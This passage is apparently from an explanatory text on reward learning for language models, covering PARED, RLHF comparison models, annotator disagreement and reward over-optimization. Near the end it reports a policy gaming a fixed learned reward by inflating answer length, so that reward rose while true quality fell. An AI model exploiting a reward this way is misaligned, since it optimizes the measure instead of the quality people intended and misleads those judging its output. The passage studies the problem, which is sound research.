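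The classifier uses the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products. Its score is nonlinear in the features but linear in these 44 terms, so its weights are as readable as those of the earlier linear rewards. However, the method cannot learn anything the features leave out. PARED is a form of adversarial imitation, and its first step resembles likelihood IRL because, when all the weights are zero, the gradient is half the difference between the expert's average features and the model's.

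GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations in the main experiment, despite the paper's title. It answered 2,000 prompts twice, once under instructions for adults and once under stricter instructions for children. Wiliński and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters. Another language model compared the trained model's answers with those of the original Qwen model on 400 new prompts per audience. The table gives the share of comparisons the trained model won, excluding ties. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Here the expert's answer counts as the better one.

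| Training | Adults | Children | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| PARED, from the original model | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then the two quality scores as the reward | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |

PARED worked best when applied after supervised fine-tuning, and did worse than fine-tuning when used instead of it. With only 500 demonstrations, however, PARED alone won 64.6 per cent of comparisons, against 57.9 for fine-tuning. On Gemma 3, a model from another family, fine-tuning followed by PARED won 61.8 per cent, but fine-tuning followed by maximizing the two quality scores won 75.9. Learning how to weight the features therefore helped the first model but not Gemma 3.

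It is also unclear why PARED helped. After fine-tuning, PARED tripled a measure of the distance between Qwen's features and the expert's even as the win rate rose, so closer imitation of the eight features can't explain the improvement. The classifiers may have partly learned the expert's writing style. They ranked a GPT-5.1 demonstration above another model's answer 87.5 per cent of the time, but the figure was 67.6 per cent when GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, with and without the audience instructions.

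PARED fits a separate classifier to each of the two audiences' demonstrations. One shared policy receives the audience as part of its prompt, and the matching classifier supplies the reward. A high helpfulness score can therefore affect the reward differently for adults and children. In terms of the 2011 clustering method, the responsibilities are all 0 or 1 because the researcher labels each demonstration with its audience. Wiliński and colleagues do not try to infer the audience of an unlabelled demonstration.

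### What a comparison reveals

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), annotators compare two answers, a reward model learns from their choices, and the language model trains on that reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models an annotator as Rust modelled Zurcher, with an extreme value shock for each answer. The probability of preferring $y$ to $y'$ is then

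$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)}+e^{r(x,y')}},$$

the formula for the driver who either changes lane or stays behind. The reward model again maximizes a likelihood.

Zeng and colleagues explain that a demonstration favours one answer over every other possible one, while a comparison favours it over a single alternative. The likelihoods of a demonstration and a comparison are the same if only two answers exist and the reference model assigns them equal probability.

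A demonstration gives little information about the answers its author would never write, as in Castro and colleagues' example of three options. An annotator can compare two such answers directly, for example a rude refusal and a dangerous answer. The annotator also doesn't need to be able to write a good answer. $Z(x)$ cancels from the likelihood of a comparison, so fitting the reward requires no further samples from the model. However, a comparison doesn't record whether both answers were good or both were bad.

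A single reward model can be trained on both kinds of data. In an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, a reward model trained on comparisons alone picked the better answer in 71.2 per cent of test pairs, and one trained on both kinds picked it in 72.6 per cent.

### One reward for people who disagree

Annotators often disagree. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) cites agreement of about 63 per cent between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6 per cent among OpenAI's labelers.

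These figures alone don't show whether annotators disagree because they make mistakes or because they want different things. Two annotators would agree 72.6 per cent of the time if everyone had the same reward and picked the better answer 84 per cent of the time, but also if 84 per cent of people always preferred one answer and 16 per cent always preferred the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the standard model assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. A common extension gives each annotator a separate inverse temperature, but this accounts only for differences in reliability.

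A single reward can serve a minority badly. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators like short answers and 30 per cent like long ones, and each annotator picks the kind they prefer nine times in ten. Short answers are then chosen in 66 per cent of the pooled comparisons, so the fitted reward is $\ln(0.66/0.34)=0.66$ higher for a short answer than for a long one. If the reference model writes both kinds equally often, training with $\beta=5$ produces short answers 96 per cent of the time, and the minority almost always gets the kind it likes less.

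Pooling can also erase strong preferences. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, three people rank three answers from best to worst as $y_3,y_1,y_2$; $y_2,y_3,y_1$; and $y_1,y_2,y_3$. Two of the three prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. No reward can reproduce this cycle, and the maximum likelihood reward gives all three answers the same value, although nobody is indifferent between them.

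### Inferring hidden groups of annotators

If nobody has recorded which group an annotator belongs to, the EM derivation for trajectories carries over to comparisons. The annotator takes the place of the trajectory, and the E-step becomes

$$z_{ik}\propto\rho_k\prod_{(y\succ y')\text{ by }i}\frac{e^{r_k(x,y)}}{e^{r_k(x,y)}+e^{r_k(x,y')}}.$$

The M-step then refits each group's reward as before.

In the example with short and long answers, an annotator who picks the long answer once has a 79 per cent probability of belonging to the minority, which rises to 97 per cent after a second such choice. The method needs several comparisons from each person and a record of which comparisons came from the same person. With one anonymous comparison each, the two groups are indistinguishable from a single group with a mild preference for short answers.

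*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) trains a network to infer a hidden variable $z$ from a person's comparisons, rather than calculating responsibilities for a fixed number of groups. The reward model $r(s,z)$ takes $z$ as an input. In a test with comparisons generated from four different reward functions, this method recovered all four. Ordinary RLHF averaged them into one, and an earlier method detected that the reward was uncertain but could not separate the four.

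The groups in that test were known and distinct. Real annotators may each provide only a few noisy comparisons, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists as an open question under what conditions such data identify individual or group rewards.

### Optimizing a reward too far

A learned reward only approximates what people want, and a model that optimizes it hard enough will find answers where the approximation is wrong. *Over-optimization* means the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this systematically. It used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators to calculate the true reward of every answer, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) explains. The gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

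*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the fitted curve as

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The curve returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. If quality peaked at a divergence of 10, the formula would predict no remaining benefit at 74.

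The 2024 paper measured quality by GPT-4's judgments and found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not prevent over-optimization.

PARED's readable features make one such failure easy to trace. Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once and kept it fixed while training the fine-tuned Qwen model. The weights on length and squared length were positive for both audiences. During training, the model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the expert's answers averaged 532. By the end, the model's answers received a higher reward than the expert's about 92 per cent of the time. The model's win rate against the original model was 58.1 per cent, compared with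 79.0 per cent after fine-tuning alone.

Refitting the classifier on recent answers during training kept the average length near 648 tokens and gave the 85.8 per cent in the table. Refitting restores the second half of the likelihood gradient. When the model's answers become longer than the expert's, comparing the two lowers the reward for length, whereas a fixed reward stays the same. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes several other methods that update the reward alongside the policy for this reason.

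Removing length from the features worked about as well after fine-tuning. The model won 83.7 per cent of comparisons when the classifier was fixed and 84.6 per cent when it was refitted. When training started from the original model, PARED with refitting won 84.6 per cent without the length feature and 72.1 per cent with it, though these figures come from separate evaluation batches. The choice of features can therefore matter more than refitting. Refitting also cannot correct an error that doesn't change the features. If the model starts stating falsehoods, the classifier can penalize them only if they change the helpfulness or harmlessness scores, the topics or the length.
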